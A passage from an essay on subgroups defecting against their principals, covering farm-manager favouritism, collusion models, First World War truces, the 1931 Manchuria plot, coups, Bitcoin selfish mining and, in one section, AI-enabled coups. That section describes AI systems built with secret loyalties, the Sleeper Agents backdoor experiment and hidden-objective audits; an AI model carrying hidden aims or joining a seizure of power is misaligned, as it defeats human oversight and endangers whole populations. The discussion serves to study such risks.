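The pickers had at least some reason for their view. Relative pay made them compete with each other while average pay stayed fixed, so if everyone picked faster, the farm kept the whole benefit. A strike or go-slow over wages has the same structure, and few people would call every such action a betrayal of the firm.

### Managers who helped their friends

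The next working paper, *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2006), studied the managers, using data from the 2003 season. By then the farm paid all its pickers piece rates but paid their managers a fixed wage.

Each manager looked after about twenty pickers. She gave each of them a row of plants, moved them to new rows when they finished, and made sure that somebody replaced full crates with empty ones. Some rows held much more fruit than others, and rows near the pillars that supported the plastic covering were hot and hard to pick. When two pickers finished at the same time, the manager decided who would go first. She also had about a hectare to cover on foot, so she couldn't attend to everyone at once. The economists calculated that a picker who waits five minutes every hour for a new crate loses about 8% of his output.

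The managers and pickers were students from eight Eastern European countries who lived on the farm and stayed for 100 days on average. Bandiera and colleagues counted a picker as connected to a manager if the two shared a nationality, lived close to each other or had arrived at about the same time. People with these connections are likely to be friends, but some of the pairs will not have been friends.

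A senior employee sent people to different fields each day, depending on how much fruit was ripe. The same picker therefore worked on some days under a manager they were connected to and on other days under one they weren't. Comparing a picker's output across those days separates the effect of connections from that of ability or likeability, which may lead people both to pick more and to make more friends among the managers.

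According to the working paper, a picker was 9.5% more productive on days with a connected manager, and under piece rates he also earned 9.5% more. Waiting about five minutes less per hour would be enough to produce this difference. The effect was stronger when fewer of the other pickers in the field were connected to the same manager, which suggests that managers had limited help to give and their friends shared it.

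This favouritism did not necessarily hurt the firm. A manager may know her friends' abilities better than other people's, or find it easier to motivate them, so directing help to them could raise the field's total output. The economists tested this by adding a bonus to the managers' fixed wage that grew with the average productivity of the pickers in the field that day. If favouring friends raised output, the bonus should have led managers to do it more. Instead, the advantage of being connected to a manager disappeared.

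The published version of the study adds the pickers' ability to the comparison. On fixed wages, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009) found, managers favoured the people they were connected to whether or not those people were good pickers. With a bonus they turned their attention to good pickers, whether or not they were connected to them. The Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues trials of this kind, summarises what changed for each group:

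- Less able pickers became less productive under connected managers than they had been before the bonus.
- Able pickers became more productive, especially those with no connection to their manager.
- More connections between managers and pickers lowered the farm's average productivity when managers had fixed wages, and had no effect on it when they had bonuses.

Favouritism lowered the farm's output because workers differed in ability and friendship was a poor guide to who would make the best use of a manager's help. Suppose a manager has ten spare minutes and can use them to help her friend pick 2 kg more or to help a faster picker pick 3 kg more. She works those minutes either way, so helping her friend takes no extra effort (c = 0), with B = 2 and E = −3. If she helps her friend, the field produces 1 kg less than it could have, and 2 > 0 > −1 satisfies the test for subgroup defection.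 If her friend is the faster of the two, her loyalty to him and her duty to the farm lead to the same choice.

In a companion study from 2007, also summarised by the Innovation Growth Lab, average productivity rose by 21% after the bonus was introduced. That is close to the 18% gain expected from raising a team's average picking experience by one standard deviation. Part of the increase came from managers aiming their help at able pickers, and the rest came from giving the least able fewer days' work and firing them more readily. Differences in earnings grew. Not everyone who had lost out from favouritism gained when the bonus ended it, because a slow picker without friends among the managers had little help before and perhaps less work afterwards.

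### Buying a supervisor's honesty

The managers received the bonus on top of their existing wages, so the farm was paying extra for their impartiality. Twenty years earlier, in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole had worked out how much an owner has to pay to keep a supervisor loyal when someone else is also trying to buy that loyalty.

In Tirole's model, an owner hires a worker and a supervisor. The worker's task is sometimes easier than it looks, and he wants to hide this because the owner pays more for work that seems hard. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the task was easy, which she can hide but can't fabricate. The worker can pay her to stay silent, and Tirole assumes that both will honour the deal.

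Suppose an easy job takes £60 worth of a worker's time and effort, and a hard one takes £100 worth. The owner pays £60 if he has proof that the job was easy. Without proof he has to pay £100, since otherwise nobody would take the hard jobs. When the supervisor finds proof, her silence is therefore worth £40 to the worker. If she is on a fixed salary, she gains nothing by reporting it, so she will accept any bribe to keep quiet.

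The owner can outbid the worker by rewarding the supervisor for each proof she hands over. If the worker can bribe her in cash, the reward has to be £40, which is all the owner stood to save, so he gains nothing by having a supervisor. But bribes tend to be worth less to the supervisor than what the worker gives up, because they have to stay secret, often take the form of favours, and are risky to accept. If she gets only 75p of value from each pound the worker gives up, his largest bribe is worth £30 to her. A reward just above £30 will then secure her report, and the owner pays about £90 for the job instead of £100.

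Nobody pays a bribe in this arrangement, but the possibility of one still costs the owner £30 every time. In Tirole's model, the owner reduces that cost by asking for less effort on work that appears hard and paying less for it. The worker then gains less by passing off an easy job as hard, but some worthwhile work goes undone.

The assumption that the supervisor can't invent evidence is important. If she could, a £30 reward for proof would also give her a reason to accuse workers whose jobs really were hard, or to demand money for not accusing them. The same problem arises whenever one party is rewarded for checking another's work, including when AI agents approve each other's output.

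### When tolerating collusion costs less

Some supervisors would report the truth without a reward. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, studied an owner who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To stop the dishonest ones from taking bribes, he has to reward every auditor, including those who would have refused a bribe anyway. He may do better by paying no reward, accepting that some auditors will collude, and relying on the honest ones.

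The repair of the figures for that case is simple. Take 100 easy jobs for which the supervisor has found proof. With a reward of £30 for each report, the owner pays £9,000 however many supervisors are honest. Without rewards, he pays £60 for each job that an honest supervisor reports and £100 for each one that a dishonest supervisor conceals:

| Honest supervisors | Cost without rewards | Cost with rewards | Cheaper for the owner |
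|---|---|---|---|
| None | £10,000 | £9,000 | Preventing collusion |
| 10% | £9,600 | £9,000 | Preventing collusion |
| 25% | £9,000 | £9,000 | Equal |
| 50% | £8,000 | £9,000 | Tolerating collusion |
| 90% | £6,400 | £9,000 | Tolerating collusion |

In general, let S be what the owner saves from an honest report, r the reward needed to outbid a bribe, and h the share of supervisors who are honest. Prevention saves him S − r per report, and toleration saves him hS on average. Toleration is cheaper when r > (1 − h)S, meaning the reward exceeds the average loss from concealed reports. Here, toleration is cheaper if more than a quarter of supervisors are honest.

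Dishonest auditors also weaken deterrence, a problem that Kofman and Lawarree stress and the table leaves out. Suppose the owner fines a worker £50 for passing off an easy job as a hard one, and a supervisor finds proof half the time. If all supervisors are honest, a worker who tries it gains £40 half the time and loses £50 the other half. He loses £5 on average, so he has no reason to try. If half the supervisors would accept £45 to stay silent, he gains £40 half the time, loses £50 a quarter of the time, and loses £5 (the bribe less the extra pay) in the remaining quarter. He now gains £6.25 on average, so workers who would have told the truth start to lie.

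A worker facing a larger fine will pay more to avoid it, so raising the fine isn't a complete answer. With the £50 fine, silence is worth £90 to him instead of £40, and the reward needed to outbid him rises from £30 to £67.50. The owner can cover the larger reward if he collects the fine himself, but not if the worker has no money to pay the fine.

The managers' friends on the farm didn't need to give them cash in return for a good row of fruit. They could offer company, favours or loyalty over the rest of the season, and the managers may have wanted nothing. The bonus, like Tirole's reward, made serving the farm worth more to a manager than serving her friends. It also had the cost that Kofman and Lawarree describe, because managers who had never favoured anyone received it too. Its large advantage over a reward for reports was that the farm paid for kilograms picked, so it didn't have to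 find out who had helped whom.

### How far one farm generalises

The farm in both studies was better suited to detecting favouritism than most offices or hospitals. It could measure each picker's output every day, managers could direct their help to particular people, and the daily changes of field meant that the same person worked under different managers. The pickers and managers were also students of about the same age who lived together far from home, which may have made friendships stronger than in most workplaces. But they knew they'd be leaving within months, so they had less time to return favours and punish people who went against the group than colleagues who expect to work together for twenty years.

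Favouring people one knows doesn't always harm an organisation. Bandiera and colleagues cite research by Laband and Piette in which editors of academic journals used their professional contacts to find papers that later had a high impact. These contacts gave the editors information about quality. On the farm, managers could see who picked fast without being friends with them, so they learned little more from friendship.

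The effect of the bonus is probably the hardest part to apply elsewhere. In a review of social incentives in organisations, Ashraf and Bandiera (2018) caution that incentives that create inequality among peers may further discourage the least productive people. They describe one notable exception, the finding that pay can reduce the bias of bosses who favour their own group. Such a bonus also needs a measure of success that managers can't easily distort. Kilograms of fruit come close, but if a school paid department heads by average exam results, they might steer weak students away from the exam instead of teaching them better.

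## Military units that acted against their own command

Generals can't monitor soldiers as easily as the fruit farm monitored its workers by weighing fruit. A commander who hears gunfire from a trench doesn't know whether anyone there is aiming at the enemy. In the First World War, troops on both sides used this to maintain truces with enemies they had been ordered to fight. In 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army, which guarded Japanese interests in Manchuria, used their distance from Tokyo to start a war their government didn't want.

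### Truces between enemies

By the end of 1914 the armies on the Western Front faced each other from fixed trenches, usually a few hundred yards apart. Great battles took up only about a tenth of soldiers' time in combat, according to Pan Macmillan's summary of *Trench Warfare 1914-18*, a 1980 book by the sociologist Tony Ashworth. The rest was small-scale fighting, which left soldiers some choice about how hard to fight. Ashworth drew on diaries, letters and memoirs from almost all of the 57 British divisions to show how soldiers used that choice to arrange informal truces, the "live and let live" system. Axelrod relied on Ashworth's evidence in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), which made the truces a standard example in game theory.

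In Axelrod's account, the cooperating unit was usually a battalion of about a thousand men, half of them in the front line at any time. A battalion was small enough to control its own men, and it held enough of the front for the enemy to blame it for any shots from there. Each battalion cooperated with an enemy battalion against the wishes of its own generals.

The Allied generals wanted steady losses on both sides because they expected Germany to run out of men first. If one side has 600,000 men and the other 400,000, and each loses 300,000, the larger side's advantage grows from 3:2 to 3:1. A battalion that kept its sector quiet was therefore obstructing the plan, though whether it did any harm depends on whose interests are considered.

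Many truces began by accident. Both sides fetched their rations after dark, so those hours were quiet, and the men carrying the food grew careless, talking and laughing on the way back. Heavy rain made attacks almost impossible, and sometimes neither side resumed them when the weather improved. In the summer of 1915 a British soldier said that it would be easy to shell the crowded supply road behind the German trenches, but that the Germans would then do the same to the British road.

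Early in the war, soldiers also agreed truces by shouting or signalling. Commanders easily stopped these by court-martialling several soldiers and punishing whole battalions, and spoken agreements became rare. Writers disagree about how rebellious the Christmas truce of 1914 was. Crocker (2016), in *The Christmas Truce*, concludes from sources of the time that it arose from the soldiers' professionalism and the conditions of trench warfare, not from defiance. Lafon, in *Christmas Truce*, describes such fraternisation as disobedience towards military authority. Both may be right, since soldiers can break a rule without meaning to protest against the war.

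The truces that lasted were unspoken. Soldiers fired their weapons, but at the same places and times every day. One British colonel learned the German routine so well that he knew to the minute where the next shell would land. The British fired a gun at seven every evening, and some Germans crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. Anyone listening at headquarters would have taken the firing for aggression, but the enemy could tell it was harmless. *Why Blackadder Goes Forth could have been a lot funnier* (2013), an activist article that quotes a 1968 paper by Ashworth at length, describes British and German patrols that met at night and pretended not to see each other.

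Each side also had to show that its restraint was a choice, because an enemy who mistook it for weakness might attack. German snipers showed the British what they could do to a man by firing at one spot on a cottage wall until they cut a hole in it. If one side went beyond what the other would accept, the reply was often two or three times as heavy. A British officer wrote that his men rarely used rifle grenades because the Germans sent back three for every one.

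Such heavy retaliation could easily have started an endless exchange. Axelrod suggests that these exchanges usually died out because many shots missed and the side at fault often did not retaliate in turn. If each side fires three grenades for every one that hits its trench, and one in five hits, then one hit leads to an average of 0.6 more, and those lead to 0.36, for a total of about 2.5 hits including the first. If more than one grenade in three hit, each round would on average produce more hits than the one before.

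About every eight days, a new battalion replaced the one at the front. If the newcomers had known nothing of the truce, the two sides would have had to start it again each time, and a departing battalion could have broken it on its last day without suffering for it. The outgoing troops therefore explained the local arrangements to their replacements. Sometimes a veteran just told a newcomer that the Germans would leave him alone if he left them alone.

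Artillerymen were harder to bring into the arrangement because they fired from well behind the lines, where the enemy could rarely hit back. The infantry gave food to the artillery's forward observers and asked them not to start trouble. Ashworth also describes a cleverer method, in which infantry who were being shelled got their own gunners to shell the enemy's infantry, who then pressed the enemy gunners to stop. This worked better than shooting at the enemy's guns, which were hard to reach. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) points out that Axelrod left this method out.

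Cooperation also changed how the soldiers saw each other. After a German salvo interrupted a friendly encounter, a soldier from a Saxon regiment climbed onto his parapet, apologised and blamed the Prussian artillery. Ashworth wrote in 1968 that soldiers' sense of "we" came to include the enemy, and "they" came to mean the staff officers behind the lines. Cooperation had a similar effect on players in the online threshold game.

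### Why raids ended the truces

Headquarters could order an attack and see whether the men left their trenches. Between attacks, it relied on reports from the units it was trying to check. One unit that had to prove it had patrolled no-man's-land sent headquarters a piece of German barbed wire, cut from a coil it kept for the purpose.

Raids were much harder to fake. Between ten and two hundred men entered the enemy's trench to kill or capture whoever was in it. A successful raid produced prisoners, and a failed one usually produced casualties among the raiders. The command could count both, like the kilograms of fruit on the farm, but getting this information now meant losing lives.

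The soldiers understood this. One of them wrote a short story, which Northcott and Alexandrova retell, about a British unit ordered to bring back a prisoner or a corpse. A soldier visits the German trench and offers money and a stray dog to anyone who will volunteer as a prisoner. The Germans refuse, but they give the British the body of a man who has just died, on condition that they bury him decently. The unit fulfills its orders without fighting. In reality, no such trade in bodies existed.

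Raids also disrupted the normal course of retaliation. A battalion that had just been raided didn't know whether another raid would follow. Headquarters rather than the battalion decided how strongly to reply, so the troops could no longer let the fighting die down. Men who had lost friends also wanted revenge, which made peace harder to restore even where the troops had some freedom to do so.

According to Axelrod, the British command adopted raiding to show the French that it was doing its share, not to end the truces. It also hoped that raids would raise morale and cause more German than British losses. He doubts that the command knew it was destroying the conditions for restraint. Ashworth found that tunnelling under enemy trenches also broke truces, as did disagreements between front-line troops and other parts of the same army.

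### Whether holding fire was a sacrifice

Axelrod saw the truces as cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In his account, a battalion always gained by firing to kill, because a weaker enemy improved its chances in any later battle, but both were better off if neither did. Because they faced each other for weeks, each could make its restraint depend on the other's, as in tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

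The statistician Andrew Gelman used the same history to dispute the payoffs. In *Mathematical vs. statistical models in social science*, Gelman (2005) argued that shooting was dangerous whether or not the other side was shooting, so soldiers had no motive to fight until their commanders gave them one. Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) agreed and added that in this case the fighting needs explaining, not the cooperation. Gelman, who published *Methodology as ideology* in 2008, later acknowledged that the political scientist Joanne Gowa had made much the same criticism in a 1986 review of Axelrod's book.

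A few numbers show what the disagreement is about. Suppose firing on the enemy is worth 3 to a unit because it weakens a future attacker, and enemy fire costs the unit 5. Firing also gives away the unit's position, which costs it either 1 or 4. These are the unit's payoffs:

| Cost of giving away the position | Neither fires | Only this unit fires | Only the enemy fires | Both fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
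| 1 | 0 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −5 | −6 |

If the cost of firing is 1, the unit does better by firing whatever the enemy does (2 > 0 and −3 > −5), and this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 4, holding fire is always better and there is no dilemma. A reader commenting on Gelman's blog post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years in my criticism of Axelrod’s* (2010) objected that Gelman had overlooked repetition. But repetition is needed to explain restraint only if firing is the better choice in a single round, which is the point in dispute.

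Both sides may be right about different people. A soldier who fires takes most of the risk himself, while some five hundred men in the front line share the benefit of a weaker enemy. Holding fire can therefore be the safest choice for each soldier even if the battalion would gain from shooting. But gunners can do a lot of damage at little risk to themselves, so the first row of the table fits them better.

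Gelman's objection explains why soldiers stopped shooting, but not why they then needed warnings, reprisals and careful handovers. Orders from above can explain that. Suppose that, in the second row, officers impose a penalty of 2 on a unit for holding its fire. Holding fire now brings −2 if the enemy is quiet and −7 if he isn't, while firing still brings −1 and −6. A unit now does better by firing whatever the enemy does, but both units would still prefer a truce (−2) to a battle (−6), so the punishment has created a prisoner's dilemma. Soldiers could escape it by firing to miss, which satisfied the officers and hurt nobody.

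Neither account explains why truces existed in some places and not in others. Ashworth estimated in his 1980 book that truces held about a quarter of the time. His 1968 paper, based on the records of two battalions, classed 35 to 50% of front-line sectors as quiet outside major offensives and 20 to 25% as active, with the rest unclear. Northcott and Alexandrova note that truces formed overwhelmingly between ordinary units, because elite units had different attitudes and incentives, and that the prisoner's dilemma does not explain this. Breaches were also common, but two players who both use tit for tat and start by cooperating should never defect. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about*, also treats the sporadic attacks and contained reprisals as evidence against the tit-for-tat account.

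The details of tit for tat are probably wrong, and the original payoffs may not have formed a prisoner's dilemma. There is much stronger evidence that soldiers rewarded restraint and punished breaches, because they described doing so in their letters.

### The officers who started a war in Manchuria

Unlike the trench soldiers, who did less than their generals wanted, a few Japanese officers went far beyond what their government wanted in September 1931. The Kwantung Army's roughly 10,000 men guarded the South Manchuria Railway and Japan's leased territory in north-east China. Two of its staff officers, Colonel Itagaki Seishirō and Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji, wanted Japan to take all of Manchuria, but the cabinet in Tokyo wanted to settle its disputes with China by negotiation.

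Rumours of a plot reached Tokyo, and Emperor Hirohito urged caution. According to Alexander's *Japan Begins the March to Disaster*, the war minister, Minami Jirō, sent General Tatekawa Yoshitsugu to Mukden (now Shenyang) on 15 September to warn the army against rash action. The plotters learned of his journey and brought their plan forward. When Tatekawa arrived on the evening of 18 September, Itagaki took him to a restaurant before he had delivered the warning.

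Events then moved quickly:

1. Late that evening a small party of soldiers set off explosives beside the railway near Mukden. The damage was so slight that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. The Kwantung Army blamed Chinese troops, attacked their barracks and had control of the city by the next day.
2. On 19 September the cabinet decided not to let the fighting spread. The Kwantung Army continued its advance and on 21 September occupied the city of Jilin, well outside the zone it was supposed to guard.
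3. The advance left few troops in Mukden, which gave the plotters a reason to ask for help. General Hayashi Senjūrō, who commanded the Japanese army in Korea, sent a brigade across the border on 21 September without the emperor's permission, which he needed.
4. On 22 September the cabinet agreed to pay for the brigade, and the emperor approved the crossing after the fact, with a warning to be more careful in future.

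Over the following months the army occupied most of Manchuria, and in 1932 it set up a puppet state there called Manchukuo. The cabinet fell in December 1931. Naval officers murdered the next prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in May 1932, and no party politician led a Japanese government again until after the Second World War. Japan announced its withdrawal from the League of Nations in 1933, after the League refused to recognise Manchukuo.

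Full-scale war with China followed in 1937. By the end of that year, more than 800,000 Japanese troops occupied 150,000 square miles of Chinese territory, according to Asian Review of Books' *Curse on This Country*. The seizure of Manchuria didn't make this war inevitable, but Orbach argues in *Curse on This Country* that the armed forces' habit of rebellion drew the government further and further into China and made the Pacific War possible.

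### Why the defiance paid

Before the explosion, the cabinet could keep the peace by doing nothing. Afterwards it had to either accept the advance or order the army back, which would have meant a public quarrel with it during a popular campaign. Suppose peace is worth 0 to the cabinet, an occupation −4, and a forced withdrawal −7. The cabinet would never choose an occupation in advance, but once the army has moved, it would rather accept one than force a withdrawal. Officers who foresee this can make the decision themselves by advancing without orders.

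The plotters also have to consider what happens if the government calls them back. Suppose they gain 5 if the government accepts the occupation, and lose 3 if the plot fails and the punishment is light. They gain on average if the chance of acceptance is above 3/8. If the army executes failed plotters, so that they lose 20, the chance must be above 80%. Light punishment therefore encouraged even plots that were more likely to fail than to succeed.

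The plotters had good reason to expect leniency. In 1928 Colonel Kōmoto Daisaku of the same army had arranged the murder of Zhang Zuolin, the Chinese warlord who ruled Manchuria. The army disciplined him only for failing to guard the railway and moved him to the reserve. The prime minister resigned after angering the emperor over his handling of the case. When the army uncovered a plan for a coup in Tokyo in October 1931, it confined the leading officer for a few weeks. WordDisk's *Curse on This Country*, an encyclopedia entry on Orbach's book, describes long-standing leniency towards right-wing rebels whose motives seemed pure.

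Authority over the army was also divided. The cabinet controlled money and foreign policy, but the constitution gave supreme command to the emperor, and the general staff reported directly to him. The emperor usually approved what his advisers had agreed, so in practice no one was clearly responsible for stopping the army. The war minister, a general, could bring down the cabinet by resigning. Once Hayashi's brigade had crossed the border, the cabinet could have refused to pay soldiers already in the field, or the emperor could have disowned them, but neither was willing.

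Orbach traces this weakness to a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable at the time but gradually loosened the government's control of its forces. In a review of *Curse on This Country*, Godart (2019) lists the episodes the book connects, from an expedition to Taiwan in 1874 through the murder of Queen Min of Korea to an army rebellion in February 1936. Orbach also points to the example of the shishi, rebellious samurai of the 1860s whom later officers admired. Elkus, who reviewed the book on his blog, had earlier written that a shared myth can guide a group that has no real strategy. Such a myth may have helped officers predict, without asking, what sympathetic colleagues would do.

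Historians disagree about who was defying whom. Alexander thinks Minami likely knew of the plot and approved, even though he sent the general who was supposed to prevent it. If so, part of the army's leadership belonged to the subgroup, and only the cabinet and perhaps the emperor were outside it. Herbert Bix, in *Hirohito and the Making of Modern Japan* (2000), blames the emperor more, for approving acts he could have condemned. Orbach's emphasis on open defiance fits the officers' conduct well, but defiance could succeed only if superiors were willing to forgive it, and tacit support from above would explain why so many were.

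The plotters' careers benefited from it. Hayashi became prime minister in 1937 and Itagaki war minister in 1938. Ishiwara rose to a senior post on the general staff. In 1936 he went to Manchuria to stop Kwantung Army officers from interfering in Inner Mongolia, and one of them, Mutō Akira, replied that they were only doing what Ishiwara had done.

### Why a coup needs many soldiers

In February 1936, young officers led roughly 1,500 soldiers into central Tokyo, killed several leading politicians and seized government buildings. They had far too few men to fight the rest of the army and hoped it would take their side. Some generals hesitated, but the emperor demanded that the army put down the revolt. Loyal troops surrounded the rebels, most of whom surrendered within four days, and the army later executed the ringleaders.

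Most coups depend on what the rest of the army does. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) describes them as coordination problems, in which officers try to choose the same side as everyone else because they fear both civil war and backing the loser. Plotters therefore try to capture broadcasting stations, so they can convince every officer that the coup has already succeeded and that anyone still resisting would be doing so alone.

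Suppose a country has ten military commanders and a coup succeeds if at least six join. A commander who joins gets a payoff of 4 if the coup succeeds and −10 if it fails. A commander who stays loyal gets −2 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Joining is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 5/8. Nobody joining and everybody joining are both Nash equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the commanders expect each other to do. When all ten are loyal, the smallest group that can gain by deviating together has six members.

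The plotters have to find those six without approaching someone who will betray them. If each recruit has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, independently of the others, a plot with five members has a 77% chance of staying secret, and one with fifty has an 8% chance. Plotters can reduce this risk by telling most soldiers nothing and giving them orders that look normal. The Kwantung Army largely used this method, and the soldiers who attacked Mukden didn't need to know that their own side had caused the explosion. A plot's need for many participants therefore protects a government best when the participants know what they are taking part in.

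### Coups without soldiers

AI could weaken this protection by doing the work that plotters now need people for. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that with sufficiently advanced AI a very small group, or even one person, could take over a country, including an established democracy. They expect AI systems to become able to replace soldiers and officials, and they expect governments to let them do so. Their third premise is that a few people could control what those systems do, which could happen in any of these ways:

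- Political or military leaders replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them personally, and no longer need human supporters.
- Developers build secret loyalties into AI systems. Military robots, for example, might pass every safety test and still carry out a coup after the army had deployed them.
- A few people in an AI company or a government have sole access to very capable systems, and use their help with strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design to gain power.

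In the example with ten commanders, if machines loyal to a plotter take over four of the commands, he needs the support of only two human commanders instead of six. If the machines take over six, he needs none. The other four commanders could all refuse to join him without changing the outcome, as long as six commands are enough to win.

The argument is a forecast about systems that no army yet has. Governments may automate slowly, keep people in charge of weapons, or use systems from several suppliers so that no single one controls enough of the force. Davidson and his co-authors recommend using several suppliers for critical systems, along with rules against misuse, checks for secret loyalties and wider access to the most capable models. Using several suppliers works only if their systems are independent. If five companies all adapt the same model, one hidden loyalty might affect all five.

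Machines also depend on people for electricity, repairs and fuel, so a large-scale strike could still stop a regime that had no human soldiers. But a strike takes time to organise, and people may be afraid to strike against armed machines. This check would be weaker if machines also did most of the repairs.

Researchers have tested parts of the claim about secret loyalties. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained language models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) asked four teams to find a concealed aim in a model. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which couldn't inspect the model's internals or its training data, failed. The experiments suggest that an aim can be hidden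 in a model and that inspectors with good access have a fair chance of finding it, though neither experiment involved a military system or loyalty to a person.

Developers can also build AI systems that refuse to take part. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for order otherwise. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the AI company Anthropic asks them to refuse, as soldiers, officials and ordinary employees sometimes have, to help with illegitimate seizures of power.

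AI systems trained to refuse illegitimate orders could be a better safeguard than soldiers, who have joined many coups and may obey out of fear. But copies of one model, unlike the people in an army, are likely to make the same judgement at the same time, so every copy may obey an order that the model wrongly accepts as legitimate. Outsiders would also have to check that the developer had trained the model to refuse, as promised, since the developer might be the one planning the coup.

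If the rule is to follow the law, someone also has to decide what is lawful, and coup leaders usually claim to be acting legally. What counts as lawful can also change quickly. Hayashi had no authority to send his brigade over the border from Korea on 21 September 1931, so a machine that obeyed only lawful orders should have refused to go, but by the following evening he had the emperor's approval.

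## Mining pools that break the rules of a cryptocurrency

Bitcoin, the first widely used cryptocurrency, has no authority that can order participants to comply, as a government can order its troops. Its design relies instead on paying coins to the people who maintain its records, and for years most experts believed that these people would earn the most by following the rules. But the rewards, like the fines in the token game, can keep individuals from breaking the rules and still fail to stop a group that acts together.

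### How Bitcoin pays its miners

Bitcoin records payments in a public ledger called the blockchain. Each block holds a batch of payments and a reference to the previous block. People called miners add blocks by solving a puzzle, which requires trying one number after another, so a miner's chance of finding the next block equals their share of all the computing power in use. The miner who finds a block receives new coins and the fees on the payments in it. After every 2,016 blocks, the software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that a new block appears about every ten minutes.

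Sometimes two miners each find a block at nearly the same time, and the chain splits into two branches. The rules require miners to build on the longest branch they know of, or on the one they heard of first if there is a tie. Once one branch becomes longer, everyone moves to it. The blocks on the other branch become orphans, which earn their finders nothing.

A miner with one machine might wait years to find a block, so most miners join pools and share the reward whenever any member finds one. Pooling makes a miner's income steadier without changing the average, and it also lets thousands of miners act as a single group.

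A pool with more than half of the computing power could take over Bitcoin, because it could build the longest chain by itself and ignore everyone else's blocks. People generally believed that a smaller group couldn't earn more than its fair share by breaking the rules.

### Selfish mining

Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed that this view was wrong. In the strategy they called selfish mining, a pool keeps its new blocks secret and publishes them at moments that turn other miners' blocks into orphans. Let α be the pool's share of the computing power, and let its lead be the number of blocks by which its secret branch is ahead of the public one. *Where does the 33.33% threshold for selfish mining come from?* (2025) restates the strategy as a few simple rules:

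1. When the pool finds a block, it keeps the block secret and starts building on it.
2. If an honest miner finds a block when the pool has no secret blocks, the pool builds on the honest block like everyone else.
3. If an honest miner finds a block when the pool's lead is one, the pool publishes its own block at once. The two branches are now tied, and whoever finds the next block settles the race.
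4. If an honest miner finds a block when the lead is two, the pool publishes both of its blocks. Its branch is now one block longer, so everybody switches to it and the honest block becomes an orphan.
5. If the lead is more than two, the pool publishes its oldest secret block and carries on. The honest block will become an orphan later.

The pool risks losing a block only in a tie. If the pool finds the next block, it collects the rewards for both of its blocks. If an honest miner finds the next block on the pool's branch, the pool and that miner get one reward each. If an honest miner finds it on the other branch, the pool gets nothing. γ is the share of honest miners' computing power that builds on the pool's block in a tie. γ depends mainly on how quickly the pool can spread its block through the network.

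Eyal and Sirer found that the pool earns more than its fair share when

α > (1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ)

The pool needs more than a third of the computing power if no honest miners build on its block (γ = 0), and more than a quarter if half of them do (γ = 1/2). This threshold measures how large a colluding subgroup the protocol can withstand.

The pool's share of the blocks that end up on the main chain, and so of the rewards, is

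R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

For a pool with 40% of the power and γ = 0, the top line is 0.4 × 0.36 × 1.6 − 0.064 = 0.1664 and the bottom line is 0.344. The pool therefore earns about 48% of the rewards. The formula gives these results for other sizes:

| Pool's share of computing power | Share of rewards if γ = 0 | Share of rewards if γ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 18% |
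| 30% | 27% | 33% |
| 40% | 48% | 53% |
| 45% | 65% | 68% |

Above the threshold, each member's income rises as the pool grows. With γ = 0, members of a pool with 40% of the mining power earn 21% more than they would by mining honestly, and members of a pool with 45% earn 45% more. Outsiders therefore gain by joining, and existing members gain by admitting them. Eyal and Sirer expected such a pool to grow until it had a majority, although they acknowledged that some miners would refuse to join out of fairness or loyalty to the system.

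"Majority Is Not Enough" also warns that a pool could bring γ close to 1, and the threshold close to zero, by adding many fake participants to the network. These do no mining but pass on the pool's block and ignore its competitor. The paper proposes that miners who see a tie choose a branch at random, which would fix γ at 1/2.

### What honest miners and users lose

Selfish mining works because the honest miners waste more than the pool does. With α = 0.4 and γ = 0, Eyal and Sirer's equations give these results for every 1,000 blocks that miners find:

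| | Found | On the main chain | Orphaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 400 | 341 | 59 |
| Honest miners | 600 | 364 | 236 |
| Total | 1,000 | 705 | 295 |

The pool's 341 blocks are 48% of the 705 on the chain, but it would have had 400 by mining honestly. The pool therefore earns less at first than it would have honestly. It earns more only after Bitcoin's software makes the puzzle easier because the chain is growing too slowly.

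If the pool starts the attack just after a difficulty adjustment, the next 2,016 blocks take about 20 days instead of 14, and the pool earns about 169 fewer blocks in that period than it would have by mining honestly. It roughly makes up the loss over the following 14 days. The attack therefore takes nearly five weeks to break even, and meanwhile the pool has to pay its members and keep them from leaving.

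Honest miners lose from the first day. After the adjustment, they receive 516 of every 1,000 rewards instead of 600. The pool gains the 84 they lose, and everyone's machines cost as much to run as before, so selfish mining only transfers money from honest miners to the pool. Whether it harms the system as a whole depends on how it affects people who use Bitcoin for payments. Their payments take longer to go through until the difficulty falls, and more of them end up in orphaned blocks. Users also get less protection for the same electricity, because with 30% of blocks wasted, an outsider would need only about 70% as much computing power as before to overtake the public chain. Any such harm meets the test for subgroup defection, since the miners' gains and losses cancel out.

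### Pools that sabotage one another

Pools can also attack each other instead of the network. To pay members fairly, a pool measures each member's work by having them submit partial solutions, which solve an easier version of the puzzle. Occasionally a partial solution also solves the real puzzle and wins a block for the pool. A dishonest member can submit the ordinary partial solutions and discard the winning ones. He can't claim the block himself, because the solution already names the pool as the recipient of the reward, but he still gets paid.

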